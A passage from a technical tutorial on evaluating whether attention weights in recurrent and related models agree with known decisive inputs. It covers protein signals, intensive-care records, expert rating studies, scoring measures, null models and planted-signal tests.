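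The invented protein does not count as a hit because its lift is only 1.5 times that of the shuffled copy. The cut-offs of 2 and 5 are conventions, and a researcher who prefers other values should choose them before seeing the weights.

Near misses, where attention peaks beside the signal, should have their own row because hidden states mix neighbouring inputs, so the peak may still reflect the signal. For a model that reads only left to right, only peaks to the right of the signal should count as near misses. A near miss is still weaker evidence than a hit because the model might have used the neighbouring inputs instead.

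The record of each case should contain the selection rule, the model version, the predicted label and probability, $T$, the marked positions, and the full list of weights for both sequences. A heatmap image is not enough, because readers cannot recompute the lift from it.

### Three proteins with known signals

Biologists have identified the sorting signals of some proteins by experiment, so these signals work well as inputs known to be decisive. MULocDeep reads a protein with two stacked BiLSTM layers, followed by attention. An earlier model, DeepLoc, put convolutional layers before its LSTM. Jiang and colleagues left them out of MULocDeep so that each attention weight would belong to a single residue, but each hidden state still carries information from residues on both sides.

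To demonstrate the attention weights, they chose three proteins:

| Protein | Destination | Known signal | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SV40 large T antigen, from a virus | Nucleus | PKKKRKV, 7 residues | Interior |
| Lactalbumin, a milk protein | Outside the cell | Signal peptide, listed as 29 residues | Start |
| COX4, part of an enzyme | Inner membrane of the mitochondrion | Transit peptide, 25 residues | Start |

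The model predicted all three destinations correctly. Jiang and colleagues plotted the weights along each protein and reported that the regions of high attention matched the known signals. They showed this match in a plot but did not report attention mass or lift. The last ten residues of the signal peptide listed for lactalbumin belong to the mature protein, which begins at residue 20, so attention on them shouldn't count as a hit.

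A control in the same study affects how much weight to give the lactalbumin and COX4 cases. Jiang and colleagues found that attention rose towards the ends of proteins from all ten parts of the cell they studied, and that some of the rise remained after they shuffled each protein's residues. The signals of lactalbumin and COX4 sit at the start, where the model tends to put attention anyway. When they divided the real weights by the weights from the shuffled sequences over groups of proteins, the ratio near the start was much higher than 1 for secreted and mitochondrial proteins, and close to 1 for nuclear ones. So position can't explain all of the attention on these two kinds of signal. Comparing lactalbumin and COX4 each with its own shuffled copy would show whether this is also true of those two proteins individually.

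Shuffling a protein could change MULocDeep's attention weights even if the model never used the signal, because shuffling can also make the input less informative. The model describes each residue with 25 numbers, 20 of which normally come from a search for related proteins. A shuffled protein has no related proteins, so a new search would probably find nothing, and the software would fill in generic values. Shuffling the 25-number descriptions after the search avoids this problem.

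SV40 large T antigen is the most convincing of the three because its signal is in the interior of the sequence. The signal is mostly lysine (K) and arginine (R), which are positively charged, and the model might put high weights on any cluster of these residues. A good match would be a protein that has a similar cluster but does not go to the nucleus.

The weights that Jiang and colleagues plotted are also averages over MULocDeep's 41 attention heads. If one head put all its weight on a single residue and the others put none there, the average would be only 0.024. The next layer receives the 41 context vectors separately, so one head can affect the prediction much more than another. A peak in the average may therefore come from heads that hardly affect the prediction. The full model also combines eight networks trained on different parts of the data, so a complete record would include which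 network the weights came from.

Jiang and colleagues picked three famous examples, so their three hits don't set a lower bound on the hit rate for proteins in general. Even three hits in a random sample of three would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true hit rate as low as 37%, because $0.37^3 \approx 0.05$. The cases do show that high attention can coincide with a known signal, including one away from the ends, and this was a good reason to go on to larger groups of proteins.

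### An intensive-care map that looks right

Kaji, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *An attention based deep learning model of clinical events*, trained LSTMs on up to 14 days of intensive-care records from MIMIC-III. For each day, the models predicted sepsis (a dangerous response to infection), a heart attack, or treatment with the antibiotic vancomycin. The next-day AUC was 0.876 for sepsis, 0.823 for heart attacks and 0.833 for vancomycin. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random day with the event above a random day without it, so guessing would score 0.5. When the heart attack model predicted an event for the next day, it was right only 2% of the time, which is possible despite the high AUC because heart attacks were rare.

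The attention layer in these models comes before the LSTM and applies to the inputs themselves. If $x_k$ holds the 14 daily values of variable $k$, such as a drug or a blood test, then

$$a_k = \text{softmax}(W_k x_k), \qquad y_k = a_k \odot x_k$$

and the LSTM receives $y_k$. This avoids the problem of weights that belong to hidden states, but it creates others. The weights for each variable sum to 1 over the days, so the uniform value is 1/14, or about 0.07. A weight of 0.30 for nitroglycerin on day 4 means that day 4 stands out among the days for nitroglycerin. It gives no information about whether nitroglycerin matters more than blood pressure, and a variable that the LSTM ignores completely still has weights that sum to 1. The softmax also runs before the model masks the empty days of a short stay, so the weights on the real days may need rescaling.

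Each weight can depend on the variable's values on all 14 days, including later ones. A high weight on the day before a heart attack is therefore evidence of an early warning only if the researcher computed it without the values from later days.

Kaji and colleagues showed maps for three patients. For the patient who had a heart attack, the variable that stood out on the day was nitroglycerin, which widens blood vessels. For the patient with sepsis, the antibiotic ceftriaxone and the stomach drug ranitidine stood out in the days before. For the patient who received vancomycin, the variables included cefepime, another antibiotic, and phenylephrine, which raises blood pressure.

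A doctor would probably find these maps sensible. Nitroglycerin is a standard treatment for heart attacks, doctors often add vancomycin to cefepime, and severely ill patients often get ranitidine to prevent ulcers. But doctors give these drugs because they already suspect something or know how ill the patient is. A model that relies on nitroglycerin to predict a heart attack is using the doctor's suspicion, and it may fail when nobody suspects one yet, which is when a warning would be most useful. Kaji and colleagues acknowledged that such a model would "simply reflect the clinician's previous assessments back at them". They had removed vancomycin from the inputs of the vancomycin model, and troponin, the blood test that defined a heart attack, from those of the heart attack model, but other treatments carried much of the same information.

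If the weights do reflect what the LSTM used, the maps were valuable because they revealed this weakness. Someone who checked the maps only for agreement with medical knowledge would have mistaken the weakness for a success.

Other work suggests that the problem is widespread. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on 42.9 million hospital admissions without test results or vital signs. The models received demographic and admission details plus the first day's charges, which list what clinicians ordered and did. Their AUC was 0.89 for death in hospital and 0.82 for a long stay, compared with 0.95 and 0.86 for published models with full records. The study did not examine attention, and the comparison is loose because the patients and hospitals differed. But the results show that clinicians' actions are enough to predict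 these outcomes fairly well.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues distinguish data that a clinician's decision creates, such as the order for an unusual test, from data about the patient's body, such as the result. Before looking at any weights, a researcher can label each decisive input in the reference set as an action or a measurement, then count the hits for each group separately. Some inputs will be hard to classify. For example, the heart attack model gave high attention to the daily maximum of haematocrit, the share of red cells in the blood. Kaji and colleagues suggested that anaemia or intravenous fluids could explain this. If fluids were the explanation, the measurement would reflect a treatment.

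The intensive-care study also shows how easily people can explain an attention map after seeing it. The weights have no sign, so they don't show whether a variable raised or lowered the predicted risk. Kaji and colleagues suggested that a fall in diastolic blood pressure might signal septic shock and that a rise might signal the fluids given to treat it, so they could explain a change in either direction. They explained the attention on lisinopril and furosemide by saying that patients with low blood pressure from sepsis often receive them, but both drugs lower blood pressure, and doctors would normally withhold them from those patients.

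### Asking experts to judge the maps blind

Experts can also rate heatmaps directly, which helps when there is no reference set. These ratings measure plausibility, and they mean little unless the experts also see alternative heatmaps without knowing where each one came from.

*Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018) reports a comparison of this kind for a convolutional network with attention rather than a recurrent model. For each of 100 randomly drawn predicted codes, a physician read the code's description and four 14-word snippets from the patient's discharge summary, then picked every snippet that adequately explained the code. The physician was not shown the names of the methods that had selected the snippets.

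| Source of the snippet | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 46 | 22 |
| Word matching with the code's description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 |

The other rows are needed to interpret the 46 out of 100. The second row matters most, because word matching uses no information about the network and did about as well. With one physician and 100 codes, a gap of two is well within chance. A physician can therefore find a snippet convincing even if it has no connection to how the model made its prediction. The comparison slightly favoured word matching, since Mullenbach and colleagues left out cases where no text matched the description.

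Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) tried to reproduce these ratings in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, but the surviving files no longer showed which method had produced which snippet. They reran the methods and matched the snippets as well as they could. Attention scored 54 instead of 46, and the network without attention scored 46 instead of 36. They also couldn't simply add their own method to the comparison, because the physician had judged the original snippets side by side. A rating study should therefore record the source, document and position of every snippet, and the order in which each expert saw them.

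In *Multimodal spatiotemporal graph convolutional attention network for dynamic risk stratification* (Zhao, Hu and Fang, 2026), 12 rehabilitation specialists rated 100 randomly selected attention maps. The paper's model predicts risks for patients with rare diseases, using a graph network and self-attention instead of recurrence. On a scale of 1 to 5, the maps averaged 3.82 for clinical relevance, 4.01 for consistency with medical knowledge, 3.54 for actionability and 2.31 for potential to mislead, where lower is better. The specialists also noted that some maps emphasised unexpected features without a clear clinical reason.

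Random selection and 12 raters make this stronger evidence than a few chosen pictures. But the specialists rated only attention maps, so nobody knows what a meaningless map would have scored. A map that simply gave more weight to recent weeks might also have reached 3.8 for relevance. Zhao and colleagues warn that attention weights are not definitive explanations, and the ratings don't support their later claim that clinicians can see from the weights what "drove a particular risk assessment".

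A map's appearance also affects its rating. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked five medical experts to classify research articles with the help of attention weights from XLNet, a Transformer. For systematic reviews, the experts rated the helpfulness of the highlighted words 2.58 out of 5 when background colour showed the weights and 1.75 when bars under the words did. All the maps in a comparison should therefore use the same colours and highlight the same number of positions.

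In a good design, each expert sees the input and the predicted label, then rates several maps in random order. One map shows the attention weights, another comes from a different explanation method, and a third follows a simple rule that ignores the model, such as word matching. The set should also include a decoy, such as the attention weights moved to random positions. If experts rate the decoy almost as high as the real attention map, their ratings have little to do with where the weights fall. The experts should work independently, and some of the predictions should be wrong, without the experts knowing which.

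*How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (2026) used a smaller version of this design on a model that answers questions about medical images, again not a recurrent one. For each of 20 cases, five clinicians compared an attention map from the original model with one from a modified version, with the source hidden and the order random. They chose the map that looked more clinically reasonable and trustworthy. A forced choice can show which map experts prefer, but not whether they think either is good. The sample is also small. Over 20 cases, a clinician with no preference would choose the same source at least 15 times about 4% of the time.

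These studies leave a gap for recurrent models, although suitable ones exist for medical coding. In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) compare three coding models with attention, including LAAT, which uses a BiLSTM. They also released medical professionals' evidence annotations for 150 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, so MDACE is no longer the only public set of its kind.

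Blind rating would not have revealed the problem in the intensive-care study, because experts would probably have given the nitroglycerin map a high score. The questionnaire needs a second question for each map about whether the highlighted information would have been in the record if no clinician had suspected the condition yet.

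## Measuring agreement across a dataset

To measure how often attention falls on decisive inputs, a researcher has to score every sequence in a test set and combine the scores. Several common measures do this, but they can rank the same two models differently. Each also has its own chance level, which is often not the obvious one.

### One sentence, seven scores

Suppose annotators marked 3 words of a 20-word sentence as decisive. A model's attention weights, from highest to lowest, are 0.22, 0.20, 0.19, four of 0.05, one of 0.04 and twelve of 0.0125. The marked words have weights 0.22, 0.19 and 0.04, and the one with 0.19 comes first in the sentence.

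| Measure | How to calculate it | Score | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention mass | Add up the weights on the marked words | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Lift | Divide the mass by the share of words marked | 3 | 1 |
| Precision at 3 | Find the share of the top 3 words that are marked | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| ROC AUC | Pair each marked word with each unmarked one, and find the share of pairs in which the marked word has the higher weight | 0.88 | 0.50 |
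| Average precision | Take the precision at the rank of each marked word, and average | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Probes needed | Find the rank of the marked word that comes first in the sentence | 3 | 10.5 |
| Mass needed | Add up the weights ranked above that word | 0.42 | 0.76 |

The last column is the average score if the same weights landed on random words, with ties broken at random.

Mass and lift are the natural choice for checking what a reader of the heatmap sees, because they depend on the size of the weights. But one extreme weight can dominate them. A model with 0.45 on one marked word and zero on the other two would have the same lift of 3.

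Precision at $k$ suits a tool that shows people only the $k$ highest-weighted words. Recall at $k$ is the share of marked words that appear among those $k$. It equals precision when $k$ is the number of marked words, as it is here. With $k = 5$, precision would drop to 0.4 and recall would stay at 0.67, so the researcher should choose $k$ before seeing the weights.

Two marked words in the top three may sound convincing. There are 1,140 ways to choose 3 words out of 20, and the chance of doing at least this well is

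$$P = \frac{\binom{3}{2}\binom{17}{1} + \binom{3}{3}}{\binom{20}{3}} = \frac{51 + 1}{1140} \approx 0.046$$

About one random ranking in 22 would do as well. The same result is rarer when measured by attention mass. Only 11 of the 1,140 possible placements put 0.45 or more on the marked words, a probability of about 0.01. The two tests differ because attention mass depends on the size of the weights as well as their order.

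ROC AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) has a chance level of 0.5 however many words the annotators marked, which makes it the easiest measure to compare across datasets. But it depends only on the order of the weights, not their size. If the three marked words had weights of 0.051 and all the others 0.0498, the AUC would be a perfect 1 and the lift only 1.02. In long documents, the AUC can also be high when many unmarked words rank above the marked ones. If the 5 marked words in a 1,000-word record rank 50th to 54th, the AUC is still 0.95.

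Average precision for that record is only 0.06, so it is the better choice when the marks are few and the documents long. It is one way to calculate the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which plots precision against recall as $k$ grows. For a random ranking of $T$ positions with $R$ of them marked, its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{AP}] = \frac{1}{T}\left(H_T + \frac{R-1}{T-1}\,(T - H_T)\right), \qquad H_T = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{T}$$

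The share of marked positions, which people often use as the chance level, can be too low. With 3 marked words out of 20, the share is 0.15 but the formula gives a chance level of 0.27. The share is a good approximation with 300 marked words out of 2,000, where it is also 0.15 and the formula gives 0.153.

*Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (Zhong, Shao and McKeown, 2019) introduced two measures, probes needed and mass needed. Probes needed is the number of words someone would have to read, highest attention first, to reach the word that gives the reason for the label. Mass needed is the total attention weight on the words ranked above that word. The printed formula for mass needed adds 1, but the reported values leave it out. Both measures track a single word, so they suit data in which each reason is only a word or two long.

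Zhong and colleagues applied the probe and mass measures to a BiLSTM with attention that predicts whether one thing in a sentence is good or bad for another. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare", for example, the word marked as the reason is "hurt". Reaching the marked word took an average of 8.00 probes and 0.80 of the attention mass. Zhong and colleagues expected 0.5 of the mass by chance, and concluded that the attention systematically missed the right position.

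However, 0.5 is the chance level only when the weights are nearly equal. When they are uneven, a random word probably has a low weight, and most of the attention is on words with higher weights. The chance level is 0.76 in the 20-word example and would be 0.95 if one word held all the attention. Finding a random word in a 15-word sentence takes 8 probes on average, and the six sample sentences from this dataset in the paper's appendix all have at least 17 words. The attention was evidently a poor guide to the reason, but these figures don't show that it was worse than chance.

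When the reason is a phrase, it can matter whether a model highlights the whole phrase or scattered pieces of it. For each pair of predicted and marked spans, DeYoung and colleagues divide the number of words the two share by the number of words either one covers, and count a match if the result is above 0.5. If the annotators marked words 5 to 8, a predicted span of words 5 to 10 scores 4/6 and matches, while a span of words 7 to 10 scores 2/6 and does not. They then compute an F1 score from the number of matches.

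A model can score much lower on spans than on single words. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found that one model, which selects words with a BiLSTM on top of BERT, had an F1 of 0.32 for single words and 0.01 for spans. Attention assigns a weight to each word, so a researcher who wants to score spans first has to convert the weights into spans with a threshold, which also belongs in the plan.

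### Uniform and shuffled weights

A null model describes what the weights would look like if they had nothing to do with the decisive inputs. The simplest one gives every position a weight of $1/T$. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2023) used it in *LncLocFormer*, where a Transformer (not a recurrent model) predicts where in the cell an RNA molecule ends up. They counted a position as attended only if its weight was above $1/T$, and showed examples in which the attended positions resembled known motifs.

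The threshold $1/T$ is the average weight, so any uneven profile has some positions above it. If the weights were random draws from an exponential distribution, about 37% of them would exceed the average. The threshold is fine for separating higher weights from lower ones, but a weight above it isn't evidence of a match.

Shuffling is a better null because it keeps the model's own weights, however uneven, and randomizes only their positions in the sequence. The researcher shuffles the weights perhaps 1,000 times, recalculates the score each time, and checks how often a shuffled score is at least as high as the real one.

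Randomly shuffling a recurrent model's attention weights can make chance matches with the marked words look rarer than they are. Neighbouring hidden states tend to resemble each other, so attention often rises and falls smoothly across a sentence, and marked words tend to be neighbours too. Shuffling breaks up these smooth runs. The researcher can preserve them by rotating the weights instead, moving them all along by the same random number of positions and wrapping them round at the end. A 20-word sentence has only 20 rotations, so it can't reach a probability below 0.05 on its own, and the test has to combine many sentences.

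It is worth putting uniform weights through the scoring software as well, because the result can be a surprise. DeYoung and colleagues measured AUPRC for additive attention over a BiLSTM on seven datasets, and compared it with random scores:

| Dataset | Average tokens | Attention | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference (trial reports) | 4,761 | 0.506 | 0.014 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 3,583 | 0.525 | 0.074 |
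| Film reviews | 774 | 0.417 | 0.259 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 327 | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 303 | 0.244 | 0.186 |
| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 28 | 0.606 | 0.594 |
| eSNLI (sentence pairs) | 16 | 0.395 | 0.357 |

The highest score, 0.606 for CoS-E, is barely above the random level. By contrast, attention scores 36 and 7 times the random level in the first two rows.

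Those two rows may simply reflect tied weights. If all the weights in a document are equal, a threshold selects either every word or none. The precision-recall curve then has two points: a precision of 1 at zero recall, by convention, and a precision of $p$ at full recall, where $p$ is the share of words marked. The area under a straight line between them is $(1 + p)/2$. If we use the random scores as estimates of $p$, this area is 0.507 for the trial reports and 0.537 for BoolQ, close to the reported 0.506 and 0.525.

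This explanation is an inference, since DeYoung and colleagues don't discuss ties, but their other results fit it. The models for these two datasets did badly at their tasks (F1 of 0.43 and 0.47), and on the trial reports, removing the most attended words changed the predictions as little as removing random ones. If the explanation is right, the evidence that attention agrees with human rationales comes from the other five datasets, where its lead over random scores ranges from -0.01 to 0.16. In those five, the BiLSTM reads the output of BERT, which has already mixed information between words. Average precision avoids the problem with ties, because a block of tied weights scores $p$.

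### Weights matched for position

Using shuffled or uniform weights assumes that every position is equally likely to attract attention, which was not true of the recurrent model in *TA-RNN* (Al Olaimat and Bozdag, 2024). The model reads a patient's clinic visits and predicts whether mild cognitive impairment will have become Alzheimer's disease by the next visit. When it read six visits, most of the attention fell on the fifth and sixth for most test patients.

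Recent visits may well be the most informative. But if a neurologist marks the last visit as decisive, the weights will agree for almost every patient, including those for whom nothing notable happened at that visit. The comparison should therefore be with the weight that the same position usually gets:

$$\text{position-matched lift} = \frac{\sum_{t \in S} a_t}{\sum_{t \in S} \bar{a}_t}$$

Here $S$ is the set of marked positions and $\bar{a}_t$ is the average weight at position $t$ in other sequences. Suppose the averages at six visits are 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.12, 0.30 and 0.40. One patient's memory score fell sharply at visit 6, which has a weight of 0.42, so the ordinary lift is 2.5 but the position-matched lift is only 1.05. Another patient's score fell at visit 3, which has a weight of 0.20, so the ordinary lift is 1.2 and the position-matched lift is 2.5. The second patient's result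 is much better evidence that attention follows the event.

The model can attend strongly to recent visits without needing attention to make its predictions. With six visits, Al Olaimat and Bozdag report an F2 score (which favours finding true cases over avoiding false alarms) of 0.901 with attention and 0.905 without it. This difference is much smaller than the standard deviations, which were about 0.04.

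If sequences vary in length, the researcher must choose whether to count positions from the start or the end. Bürger, Dias Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cell Fate Decisions with Temporal Attention*, counted from the end. They trained a Transformer, again not a recurrent model, to predict whether single cancer cells would divide or die. Its input was microscope videos of the cells, with a frame every 30 minutes. They aligned the sequences at the last frame before the event and averaged the attention weights, using only cells that were treated with a chemotherapy drug and classified correctly.

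For dividing cells, attention peaked in the final frame. On a scale where the highest value is 1, it was 0.62 one frame earlier and 0.22 at the tenth frame before the event. For dying cells, attention peaked at the fifth frame before the event and was still about 0.42 at the thirtieth.

These profiles show how position matching can hide a real effect. Cells become round shortly before they divide, so the evidence is in the final frames. If $\bar{a}_t$ came only from other dividing cells, the null would include the effect the researcher wants to detect, and the position-matched lift would be near 1 however well the attention worked. The average should come from sequences in which the decisive input is absent or at a different position. In this study, the dying cells can serve as that comparison. The same model gave the two outcomes different profiles, so a fixed preference for the last frames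 can't explain both.

Even so, a peak in average attention doesn't show that the model depends on the frames at the peak. When Bürger and colleagues removed the last 50 frames, which included all those with high attention, the share of dying cells that the model identified fell only from 0.955 to 0.893.

Another way to match for position is to keep the weights fixed and swap the reference sets, scoring each sequence against the marks from another sequence of similar length. This preserves where the model tends to put weight and where annotators tend to find evidence, and removes only the pairing between each sequence's weights and its own marks.

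### From one sequence to many

The mean lift is a poor summary of a dataset. The 20-word sentence has a lift of 3, while a 500-word record with one marked word and a mass of 0.10 on that word has a lift of 50. Their mean, 26.5, is close to neither. Dividing the average mass (0.275) by the average share of words marked (0.076) gives a more sensible 3.6. With many sequences, the median lift also works.

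For AUC and average precision, the researcher should score each sequence separately and then average the scores. Pooling all the words into one ranking is misleading because the size of a weight depends on sequence length. A weight of 0.05 is average in a 20-word sentence but 25 times the average in a 500-word record.

To estimate the uncertainty of the average, the researcher can resample whole sequences with replacement and recalculate the average each time. Resampling single words would make the result look too precise, because the weights within a sequence depend on each other. For the same reason, all the records from one patient should stay together.

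With a large test set, the size of the effect matters more than its statistical significance. If the AUCs of 3,000 sentences have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of their mean is about 0.005. A mean of 0.52 would then be more than four standard errors above chance. Yet a marked word would outrank an unmarked one only 52% of the time, so the heatmaps would be of little use for finding the decisive words.

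### Reviews and sentence pairs

The largest comparison between recurrent attention and human highlights is *Human Attention Maps for Text Classification* (Sen, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2020). Crowd workers read 5,000 Yelp reviews, labelled each one as positive, negative or neither, and highlighted the words that indicated the sentiment. Three workers annotated each review, producing 15,000 human attention maps. Workers had to finish reading a review before highlighting it, because this had led to slightly higher agreement in an eight-person pilot (73% against 69%).

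Sen and colleagues trained LSTMs with additive attention on reviews of 50, 100 and 200 words, some reading in one direction and some in both. They calculated the AUC for each review, with the highlighted words as the reference, and averaged:

| Compared with the highlights | 50 words | 100 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way LSTM | 0.57–0.59 | 0.57–0.59 | 0.60 |
| BiLSTM | 0.69–0.70 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.61 |
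| BiLSTM, only words that all three workers chose | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| BiLSTM, words that any worker chose | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Another worker | 0.73–0.75 | 0.71–0.74 | 0.69–0.71 |

On short reviews, the BiLSTM scored almost as high as two people compared with each other. The comparison isn't quite fair to the people, because their highlights are all-or-nothing, while a model's score can benefit from ranking a word just below the top. Two workers who each chose 12 of 50 words and had 7 in common would score 0.73, so the last row reflects substantial disagreement between annotators and is not a strict upper limit for attention.

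Accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model's attention agrees with people. As the reviews got longer, the BiLSTM's agreement fell from about 0.69 to 0.61, while its accuracy fell only from 0.93 to 0.88. Comparing the two kinds of LSTM shows this more clearly. On 50-word reviews, the one-way model was almost as accurate as the BiLSTM (0.91 against 0.93), but its attention agreed with people far less.

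Sen and colleagues suggest that a BiLSTM agrees better because, like a human reader, it has information from both directions. Another possible explanation is that a one-way LSTM can only carry information about a word like "delicious" forward, so its attention might fall on a later position that still holds that information. Shifting the weights a few positions to the left and scoring them again would test this.

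Sen and colleagues also divided the number of positive words selected in negative reviews by the number of negative words selected. The ratio was 0.20 for people and 0.19 for the BiLSTM, but 2.28 for the one-way LSTM. The one-way model's attention therefore favoured words of the wrong sentiment, which is a more serious problem than the weak agreement with people suggested by its AUC of 0.58.

They also compared how the selected words were divided among parts of speech, such as adjectives and nouns, by correlating the human and machine proportions. Randomly selected words already scored 0.84 to 0.90, so Sen and colleagues rescaled the results to make random selection 0 and perfect similarity 1:

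$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{1 - \text{random score}}$$

The one-way LSTM on 50-word reviews and the BiLSTM on 200-word reviews both had a raw correlation of 0.93. After the adjustment, their correlations were 0.54 and 0.36, respectively.

Sentiment is an easy case because a single adjective can settle it. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders in Natural Language Inference* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2025) uses a task that requires comparing two sentences. The model predicts whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. A BiLSTM encodes each sentence, and a word's attention weight depends on how well its hidden state matches the final state of the other sentence. The study's newest reference is from 2020, so it belongs to an earlier period than its date suggests.

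The data came from eSNLI, in which annotators highlighted 18% of the words. Nguyen and colleagues evaluated the attention on the pairs in the test set where the hypothesis does follow, about 3,000 of them. For their main comparison they used a heuristic as the reference. It scores each word by its similarity to the words of the other sentence, leaving out stop words such as "the" and "at", and rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. Words above a threshold count as relevant. They then calculated the AUC against this reference for both the attention weights and the human highlights:

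| Threshold for the heuristic | Attention | Human highlights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

At thresholds of 0.5 and above, attention did only slightly better than chance, and its margin over chance was at most about half that of the human highlights. At 0.4, both attention and the human highlights fell below chance. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a low threshold makes the heuristic mark many words that people didn't highlight.

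The human scores are also modest, partly because the annotators were instructed to focus on non-obvious words and ignore those that appeared in both sentences, while the heuristic gives repeated words the highest similarity. The heuristic is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, so the table is more useful for comparing its two columns than for measuring how plausible the attention is.

Much of the attention in the examples fell on determiners and punctuation, which helps explain what went wrong. In "Two women having drinks and smoking cigarettes at the bar", the highlighted words included "the". That is useless to a person as an explanation, but a BiLSTM reading from the right has already read "bar" when it reaches "the", so attention to "the" may still give the classifier information about the bar. An AUC calculated over words can't distinguish this from wasted attention.

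The study also shows the risk of relying on one pooled number. The correlation between the heuristic and the highlights was 0.52 when all premises and hypotheses were pooled. Within single sentences it varied widely and was often not significant, partly because each sentence has so few words.

### Peaks in protein sequences

Sorting signals in proteins are stretches of residues, so it makes sense to compare them with peaks in the attention instead of single weights. In *A comprehensive benchmark of sequence-based subcellular localization predictors for human proteins*, Wefers, Gupta and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for many more proteins than the three famous examples that Jiang and colleagues plotted. The model they examined applies multi-head attention to the output of ProtT5, a protein language model, and is not recurrent. It outperformed the BiLSTM-based MULocDeep at predicting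 location among 21 parts of the cell (an average precision of 0.43 against 0.29).

Wefers and colleagues standardised each protein's attention weights to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then smoothed them over five residues. They kept peaks that rose to at least 1 and were longer than five residues. They replaced each peak with a window of 50 residues around its top and merged windows that overlapped. A window counted as overlapping a signal if it covered at least half of the signal.

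For the 184 proteins with known sorting signals, 50% of the attention peaks overlapped a signal (precision), and 76% of the signals overlapped at least one peak (recall). For the motifs in PROSITE, a general database that mostly covers functions other than sorting, precision was 18% and recall was 22%.

The contrast is encouraging, but it isn't a full null model. A 50-residue window covers an eighth of a 400-residue protein, so a randomly placed one would cover a short signal about 12% of the time, and four separate windows would cover it about half the time. The 76% therefore means little without the number of peaks per protein and the score for the same number of random windows. The PROSITE score can't serve as that baseline, because PROSITE includes whole protein domains. A 50-residue window can't cover half of a domain longer than 100 residues, which lowers the PROSITE score wherever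 the attention falls.

Many sorting signals sit at the start of the protein, so some of the overlap may be due to position alone. Placing one protein's windows at the same distance from the start of another protein would show how much of it is. The peak-finding step can also understate agreement because it sometimes misses peaks at the very ends of a sequence. Wefers and colleagues give this as one possible reason why the attention seemed to miss the signals for peroxisomes (small compartments that break down fatty acids).

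### A second model as the reference

If nobody has marked the decisive inputs, a researcher can compare the attention with a simpler model whose workings are visible. Gandin, Scagnetto and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretability of time-series deep learning models*, made this comparison using the records of 10,616 intensive-care patients with cardiovascular disease. An LSTM used 48 variables from the first 10 hours to predict whether each patient would die within the next week, and 6.6% did.

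Gandin and colleagues placed the attention layer before the LSTM, as Kaji and colleagues did, but applied the softmax across the variables within each hour instead of across time, so the weights can be used to compare variables. They averaged each variable's weight over the 10 hours and took the median over patients. They then trained a penalised logistic regression on the same data and used the absolute size of its coefficients as the reference. Across the 48 variables, the correlation between the median weights and the coefficient sizes was 0.611, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.395 to 0.763.

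The correlation of 0.611 is well above chance, since shuffling the variables would give correlations around 0 with a standard error of about 0.15. But the agreement is far from close, because one set of numbers accounts for only 37% of the variance in the other. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 48 variables as independent when some of them overlap. Creatinine and blood urea nitrogen, for example, both reflect kidney function. The result also comes from only one of the ten LSTMs that Gandin and colleagues trained.

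Each variable that changed from hour to hour had four regression coefficients (for the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum), and Gandin and colleagues used the largest as the reference. That tends to make these variables look more important than the ones with a single coefficient. The LSTM also multiplies its weighted inputs by further learned weights, so it can amplify a variable that received little attention.

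The regression predicted deaths almost as well as the LSTM (an AUC of 0.779 against 0.790), so it is a reasonable reference, though two equally accurate models can rely on different variables. A stricter null would be to train the same LSTM on shuffled outcomes and correlate its attention with the original regression coefficients. Any remaining correlation would come from properties of the variables themselves, such as how often they are recorded, rather than their relation to death.

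The two variables with the most attention were norepinephrine and phenylephrine, drugs that doctors give to patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The regression included the same drugs as inputs. If both models learned to rely on the doctors' treatment decisions, a problem that Kaji and colleagues acknowledged in their work, that alone would make the models agree.

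## Testing the check on signals planted in the data

In the sentence-pair study by Nguyen and colleagues, a BiLSTM's attention matched the reference only slightly better than chance. The model may have relied on words outside the reference set, in which case the weights could accurately reflect a model that works differently from a person. Or it may have relied on the reference words while the weights were highest on other words.

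Nobody can tell these cases apart in natural data, because nobody knows which inputs the model used. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) gives an example from a collection of newsgroup posts. The surname Kolstad appears 13 times, 11 of them in the electronics group, so a classifier probably learns it as a sign of electronics. The human annotator didn't mark it, so attention on it would count as an error.

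One solution is to build data in which only one thing predicts the label, and then confirm that the model has found it.

### Labels that only the planted signal can predict

Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, proposed a procedure for tasks with two classes:

1. Keep each example's original label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. At $r = 0.5$ the new label is a coin toss, so nothing in the original input predicts it.
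2. Change the input in a way that depends on the new label, and record where.
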